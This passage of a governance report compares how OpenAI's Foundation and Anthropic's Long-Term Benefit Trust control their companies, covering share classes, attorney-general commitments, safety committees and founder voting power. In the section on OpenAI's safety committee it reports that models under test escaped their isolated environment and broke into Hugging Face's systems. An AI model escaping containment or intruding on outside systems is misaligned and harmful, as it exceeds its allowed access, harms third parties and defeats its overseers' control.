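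The board controlled the company but could not keep the people and money that made it valuable. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had a licence to much of its technology. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled the company, but the company would have had hardly any researchers, and its former staff would have continued their work for an employer without the nonprofit's mission. Directors who cared about the mission could reasonably have concluded that standing firm would harm it more than giving in.

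The Novo Nordisk Foundation used similar power in 2025 and succeeded. Nobody was offering to hire Novo Nordisk's whole workforce, and the company would have kept its factories and patents even if employees had left. Voting control is probably worth more at a company like that than at one whose main assets are employees who can quickly move to another employer.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about AI safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors who took over after the crisis commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary. If the finding about the cause is right, the episode is poor evidence of how staff would react to a board that stopped a dangerous model and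 explained why. This board explained very little, which made it easier for employees to side with Altman.

### The plan to give up control

OpenAI's effort to restructure began with Altman's removal and return, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Fletcher School reports that the $6.6 billion investors provided in a late 2024 funding round would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. The nonprofit could still refuse to convert, but it had accepted terms that made refusing expensive.

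In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new PBC run the business while the nonprofit hired staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. The nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The PBC's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as Delaware law requires of any PBC.

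Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In an open letter, Not For Private Gain argued that giving up control would itself breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

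The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI may have had another motive. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Besides protecting a mission from investors, such rights can protect the current managers from a bidder.

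### Who holds what since October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also holds a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", but 74% is the share of the equity it doesn't own.

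Not For Private Gain, citing the PBC's certificate of incorporation, reports that shareholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would take about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes, including Microsoft's. Shareholders could remove a director for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

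The PBC's charter states the same mission as the nonprofit's. But Fortune counted six changes to the mission statement in nine annual OpenAI tax filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. These changes did not alter the PBC's legal purpose, because a tax filing does not amend a certificate of incorporation.

The restructuring also abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit previously had a stake of about 2%, according to press reports, but was entitled to everything above the caps. OpenAI has never fully disclosed the caps, so outsiders can't calculate what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose they limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old terms and would receive $312 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received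 $2 trillion under the old terms and would receive $780 billion under the new ones. Leaving aside the old 2% stake, the nonprofit receives the same amount under both sets of terms when payouts reach 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times the caps. The new terms therefore give it less if OpenAI is extraordinarily successful and more in most other cases.

A warrant makes up part of the difference by giving the Foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the Foundation's decisions about releasing models. The Foundation's wealth depends heavily on a higher valuation, whereas the people who vote at Bosch have almost nothing to gain from one.

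### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. Jennings listed hers in a statement of no objection, and Bonta listed his in an agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two lists are nearly the same.

The most important commitment, which is in the PBC's charter, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Suppose OpenAI has a model ready for release, and another month of testing would reduce a serious risk but cost $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could count the lost sales against the delay, but OpenAI's may not. They could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival get ahead or by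 leaving less money for research, so commercial concerns may still influence the decision. The memorandum also does not define "safety and security" beyond including everything the Foundation's safety committee does. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's powers is public.

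The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, to issue more Class N shares, or, with narrow exceptions, to create other shares that can vote for directors. It also needs approval for any amendment that disproportionately harms the Class N holder's rights, "including by way of merger or otherwise". The drafters evidently knew of the Delaware cases in which companies used mergers to get around protective clauses.

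The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. It can use the notice period to ask a court to intervene, but it cannot veto the proposal itself.

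The memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it, and a later attorney general could agree to that. Its terms on control apply only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell its controlling shares, but only the directors' duty to the mission, and whatever an attorney general might do about a breach, could stop OpenAI's Foundation from giving up its stock.

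Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the commitments one by one in September 2026. The table covers the main commitments not yet described and a later appointment that Stokel-Walker reports.

| Commitment | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles | It is still on OpenAI's website, with the promise to assist a rival |
| The safety committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe all PBC board meetings | Zico Kolter remains chair |
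| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| A majority of PBC directors are independent, in the PBC board's own judgment | Altman is the only manager on the board, but several directors have business ties to OpenAI |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The agreement is not public |
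| The PBC reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026; the first was due soon after |
| Foundation directors are available to meet California officials twice a year, and PBC executives every quarter | Nothing about the meetings is public |
| Directors who sit on both boards take annual training in their separate duties | No public confirmation |
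| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers | It has taken several steps, but Florida's attorney general is among those suing over them |

### Why a charity has a public enforcer

A nonprofit holds its assets for a public purpose, but members of the public can't normally sue to protect them, so the law gives that job to the state. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate there. The two attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, could therefore challenge the 2024 plan as a loss to the charity, regardless of investors' views.

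Attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's duties, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty of a PBC's directors. Under the December 2024 plan, the attorneys general could have supervised how the nonprofit spent its grants, but not how the PBC developed AI. Because the Foundation kept its powers over directors and safety, the attorneys general can now examine whether it uses those powers faithfully. If the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for breach of duty.

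As with the Hershey trust, enforcement depends on an attorney general, an elected official who may have political reasons to act or hold back. A court would also be reluctant to second-guess a technical judgment about a model. But an attorney general can credibly threaten to challenge a deal before it closes, when the company needs certainty, and both attorneys general used that threat well here. Fortune (2025) quotes Bonta as saying that he had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and would not oppose the plan in court.

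### The safety committee at work

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said there had been no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays may have been minor. Still, a delayed release does not threaten employees' jobs or shares as Altman's dismissal did, so a board can probably delay releases far more often than it can dismiss a chief executive.

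In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee has authority over development as well as release, but its approval right is of little use for decisions that never reach it. Nobody has said publicly whether staff told it about these warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation.

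### Whether control was diluted

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Kolter's testimony suggests that Weissman overstated his case, although the testimony came later and most of the details are missing.

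Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that before 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission came first in every decision, but that now the mission comes first only on safety and security and the nonprofit has no special right to govern AGI. The two boards also consist largely of the same people. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards, and both directors added in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors who owe duties to both a charity and a company may find it hard to keep those duties separate, even in good faith. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

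In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused its critics of "serious misconceptions" and said that the nonprofit would stay in control and gain resources for its mission. By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. But more money for grants does not address the critics' complaint about who decides how OpenAI develops AI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has a committee that can halt a release.

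The Foundation kept much more than it would have under the December 2024 plan, but its legal control is clearly weaker than it was under the 2019 structure. However, the events of November 2023 suggest that the earlier control was never as strong as the documents implied, and the nonprofit may find a narrow power over releases more useful than its former authority over everything.

### Musk v. OpenAI

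Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that he put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Altman's deputy, Greg Brockman, of pursuing profit without his knowledge. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts his claim at $150 billion. Musk argued that the defendants had breached a charitable trust by using money given for a public purpose for private ends, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

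The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims on May 18, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not rule on the claim against Microsoft or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a competing business.

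Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. The law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory juries' verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore have to focus on the judge's own decision. There seem to be no reports so far that Musk has filed one.

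The deadline for suing is a serious obstacle for any private party trying to enforce a mission. OpenAI's founders said that Musk had known of their plans all along. If a mission drifts in small steps, a donor may have little to complain about after the first step, and the deadline may have passed by the time the pattern is obvious.

### The delayed stock market listing

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a listing. It made the announcement because it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out listing that year, citing concerns about AI safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). He told Fortune that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait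 grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December 1, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its private fundraising target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Safety concerns may explain the delay, but weak demand would also be a reason to put off selling shares.

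A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over the PBC's balancing duty, because they would need only $2 million of stock instead of a 2% stake, worth $25 billion at that valuation. OpenAI would also have to describe the Class N rights in a public prospectus, and might have to disclose agreements that are now private.

Selling new shares would make it easier for other shareholders to remove the Foundation's appointed directors, though it would not in itself affect the Foundation's right to appoint them. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 20%, the other shareholders could reach two-thirds with about 83% of their shares instead of 90%. New investors might also ask for weaker Class N rights. The Foundation's board would have to agree to this after giving California 21 days' notice, and most of the directors making that decision also sit on the board of the company raising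 the money.

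## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without putting a nonprofit in charge of it. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC with ordinary investors. In 2023 it gave five trustees, who hold no stake in the company, the right to elect some of its directors, and they can now elect four of the seven. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on Nasdaq under a new charter that gives its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters. The founders own roughly a tenth of the stock, but they and the trustees together choose the whole board.

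### Stock that only elects directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in May 2023, as it closed a round of private funding. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter to add Class T, a new class of stock that only the trust can hold. Class T has no claim on profits or sale proceeds, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, says the trust would be able to elect a majority by 2027.

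The LTBT is a purpose trust like Patagonia's, but its powers are much narrower. Class T stock has no vote on general shareholder matters, according to the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it and replace directors who refused to stop it, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they could not order a delay themselves.

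The trust also receives advance notice of some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block major decisions. In the charter that loops analysed, the trust gets only advance notice, so it would have to block decisions through its directors. It may have stronger rights under agreements that Anthropic had not published at the time.

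### Trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have filled vacancies since then. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the rules in the final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The one-year term is a weak check on the trustees if they decide on renewals themselves. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone, which gives the company a chance to object, but Zinner mentions no veto.

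Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, which hears about new trustees in advance. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company's nominating committee to be independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the independent trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust's power has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee.

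Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only original trustee who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left within a year of the trust's public announcement. The other two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, both from the charity sector, left in January 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

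Cuéllar stayed for about seven months. In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Shah now serves with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Cuéllar's seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

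When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors and said that they hold no equity. Cuéllar's move is compatible with this, since he gave up one role to take the other. But a trustee who wants an executive job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if he cannot own shares. A waiting period of two or three years would have helped, but Cuéllar's move suggests that the trust either had no such rule or made an exception.

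### Slow to fill its seats

The trust took a year to elect its first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, who joined the board in May 2024. According to press reports at the time, the trust was entitled to one of five seats, due to rise to three that November. It elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, and did not use its right to a third seat until the following year.

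According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board that month. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had elected him, but loops infers by elimination that it was the trust. On April 14, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its directors a majority of four seats out of seven.

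That majority lasted until May, when Kreps resigned. His seat was still vacant on October 7, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, loops reports. So for several months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, if the other two shareholder-elected directors had supported him.

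The trust could have ended this by appointing someone. Finding a director for one of the world's most valuable companies takes time, particularly if many of the obvious candidates have business ties to it. But the trust's majority is a single vote, so it loses that majority when one of its seats is empty. The seat was vacant in August and September, while Anthropic was preparing to give its founders a new class of stock with majority voting power. The board had to propose the charter amendment, so the trust's directors, with half the votes, could have objected, but there is no public sign that they did.

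### Five classes of stock

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. Trading began the next day. Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time.

The founders' voting power was new. In August The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan would give Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. In September the company asked shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting structure has five classes of common stock:

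| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but only 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
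| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares differ from OpenAI's, which carry the right to appoint directors. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting extra shares that the underwriters could buy. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, its shares generally become Class A shares with votes. Those votes count within the public's 49.9% of the vote, so they don't reduce the founders' share.

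This is because the Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares carry *a* votes between them, the Class F share carries (0.501 / 0.499) × *a*, or about 1.004 times as many. With 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the founders' votes would double too. No issue of new shares can therefore end the founders' control, whereas a large enough issue would end the Novo Nordisk Foundation's control of its company.

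The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, about 240 million each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of the total without votes, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 1.7 billion of these, adding around seven percentage points to the 50.1%, perhaps more. Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, under an agreement mentioned in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, which adds a small amount.

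Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control. Bosch similarly gives the votes to people with almost no claim on the profits, but the founders' claim is still far larger. At $83 a share, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, and the fifth left after the donations would be worth about $4 billion.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. At most of them, though, the founders control the board directly.

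### Who elects each director

The general vote, in which the Class F share has a majority, now elects three directors, and the trust elects four. Before the listing, investors had their own seat. The table shows the directors as loops listed them in October.

| Director | Elected before the listing by | Seat now belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | The general vote |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | The general vote |
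| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders (investors from the private funding rounds) | The general vote |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant after Kreps resigned | The trust | The trust |

The founders can keep Razavi, an investor, or replace her with someone they choose, and no combination of other shareholders can stop them. The registration statement warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

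Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval to fill, which could weaken the trust's majority. If the founders or the rest of the board hold that approval power, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors. It could still refuse to fill the fourth seat with someone it disliked, but leaving a seat empty can do harm, as it did in 2026.

### When the founders disagree or leave

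The Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one is undecided, while Class A holders favour it by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes then also split 60–40, and the proposal passes. While the Class F share exists, public shareholders can decide the outcome only when the founders are too divided to reach a majority.

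The share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Until then, the LLC keeps its full 50.1% as founders leave, so fewer people share control. With three members left, two could cast the majority vote. If the last three included both Amodeis, who are brother and sister, the two of them could control the general vote.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will fill the three general seats on their own. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. KSL notes that companies once widely used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers. A buyer of every Class A share would need up to three years to replace the three directors those shares elect, and would still face four chosen by the trust.

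A staggered board could also hinder the trust. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove directors of such a board before their terms end only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trust's current right to remove the directors it elects is very important because the trustees act mainly through them, and it will matter more once the founders are gone.

### Who can overrule the trust

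The lawyers who designed the LTBT deliberately allowed a supermajority of stockholders to amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, their 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

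An earlier version of Anthropic's charter set thresholds for some of these votes. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause that could be satisfied in two ways. The first required the votes of several groups, including 50% of the Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round, and 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. The second required 85% of all general voting power, excluding any votes from the trust's own stock. AI Lab Watch was unsure whether this was the failsafe that Anthropic had described or whether the trust agreement contained a separate one. It also found a clause that seemed to keep Class T in existence forever unless the trust chose to convert it, though it said this reading "seems crazy".

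The confusion persisted into the autumn of 2026. The charter Anthropic adopted that September gave shareholders no way to override the trust, according to loops. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several classes and the trust's consent. Any means of removing the trust against its will would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was private. The trust looked nearly permanent from the charter alone, but the agreement probably contained terms that made it less so.

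The listing brought a new charter with new rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, examined the registration statement at length and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Other reports about Class E fit his reading. The registration statement limits employees to voting on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. A change to the trust's powers is an obvious candidate for a matter that would require someone else's agreement besides the founders'.

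KSL adds that Anthropic has allowed for the Class T stock to cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the stock, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, though these are hard to enforce against a PBC's board. Neither KSL nor Mowshowitz's summary of his conclusions gives the size of the vote needed to overrule the trust, so his claim is plausible but may not state the rule exactly.

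The trust's protection depends partly on how large that vote must be. If a bare majority of Class E is enough, the founders need to persuade just over half of their staff. If the charter requires 85%, a few hundred doubtful employees in a workforce of several thousand could protect the trust. Whether the ballot is secret would also matter, since employees may hesitate to oppose the executives who decide their pay and promotion.

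Whatever the threshold, Mowshowitz's reading implies a change in who holds the failsafe. If Anthropic had kept the old 85% test and counted the founders' new share towards it, the founders would have had 50.1% and needed another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70% of its votes, so large outside investors would have had a say. If the partners are now the employees, everyone who can overrule the trustees either works for the company the trustees are supposed to watch or helped to found it.

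### What is public and who can sue

The charter and the prospectus are public, and Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement. The exhibits Rijo highlights concern money and stakes, such as Google's right to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Two documents that were not public in early October may matter more to the trust. The trust agreement sets the trustees' duties and may include a way to remove them. The September charter also implies that the trust is party to a voting agreement. As loops points out, that agreement could oblige the trust to elect directors in particular ways, which would make the trustees less free to choose than the charter suggests.

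The LTBT is a purpose trust, so it needs an enforcer. Its designers gave that role to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes this description, which doesn't specify the percentage or the holding period, and its author admits not knowing what it means in practice.

Neither enforcer is well placed to complain that the trustees are too lenient with the company. Anthropic's managers would have to sue the trustees for supervising them too loosely. Large stockholders could sue, but they would be more likely to object to a trust that cost them money. Anthropic's list of enforcers includes nobody like Tarnwater's association of village clinics, which would suffer if the trustees neglected their job.

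Public enforcement is also weaker than at OpenAI. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so an attorney general lacks the leverage that Jennings and Bonta used in 2025. The listing makes it easier for stockholders to sue over the PBC balancing duty, since holding $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, is now enough. But that claim is against the directors, not against trustees who left a board seat empty or chose a director poorly.

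### Weak, opaque or short of expertise

Critics in 2024 said the trust might have no real power, because stockholders could overrule it on terms that outsiders didn't know. That criticism has been partly answered, since the trustees have appointed directors of their own choosing and kept their majority through the listing, when Anthropic could have told investors that it no longer needed the arrangement. Still, appointing directors is so far the only power outsiders have seen the trust use. There seems to be no public record of it removing a director or of its directors overruling management, perhaps because there has been no reason to or because disagreements are settled in private.

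Critics also ask whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. The registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Christiano, who had the clearest expertise in the field, left in 2024. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

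A defender could reply that the trustees choose directors rather than test models, and that choosing people well is a general skill. Bernanke led a large institution through a financial crisis, and Stubbs is used to weighing technical evidence. The argument would be stronger if the directors they chose were specialists, but neither member of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan or Liddell, has a background in AI research. Narasimhan does have useful experience in a business whose products can kill people and need regulators' approval. Much of the board's technical knowledge of AI therefore belongs to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the trust's directors may have to rely on him to explain the risks they are supposed to judge for themselves.

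The criticism that the trust is opaque is the hardest to answer. According to Bilanz, The Wall Street Journal objected that a body with enormous influence over the company operates under undisclosed terms. Commercial confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the rules for replacing a trustee, though it is a good reason to withhold chip prices. The registration statement and prospectus have since disclosed a good deal, but Stokel-Walker still found it unclear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board.

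Frazier calls the arrangement one of the most interesting governance experiments he has seen, and "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees may help preserve the mission but also raises doubts about the trustees' independence. The same is true of any founder who picks stewards. John Scott chose the Guardian's first trustees, and the trust's independence became clear only when later trustees had to act without him.

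The designers' defence of the override deserves more sympathy than critics usually give it. A self-appointing body with no money at stake can make serious mistakes, and if nobody can correct them, the company and its mission may both suffer. The designers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and it is reasonable to want a way to end an experiment that goes wrong. But the case for a failsafe is weaker when the people who can use it are the ones the trustees are most likely to obstruct.

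### Protection from investors and from the founders

Kahn reports the opposite complaint from some critics, who say that the structure leaves public shareholders little influence over the company's strategy. They are right, and the structure is meant to do this. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, describes the Founder LLC as insulating Anthropic's leaders from market forces. While the Class F share lasts, a bidder who bought every Class A share on the market could not elect one director. The bidder Hart and Zingales describe, who pays a premium in order to drop the mission, therefore could not buy the control needed to drop it.

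Outsiders can apply pressure through contracts as well as votes. Amazon and Google hold more than a quarter of the stock without votes, but Google and other suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Zinner notes that some of these agreements cover what happens if rent goes unpaid, and rightly adds that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them. Anthropic has about $900 billion of future commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it needs rapid growth no matter who elects its board.

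The trust is the only part of the structure that protects the mission from the founders, but it has much less of an advantage against them. The founders run the company and control three board seats and the general vote. They also have a place on the committee that hears about new trustees. When the trust fills its four board seats, its directors form a majority and could dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those directors, because the general vote does not extend to the trust's seats. Rewriting the charter would ordinarily also need the board's approval, so four determined directors could stop it. Most founder-controlled technology companies have no comparable check.

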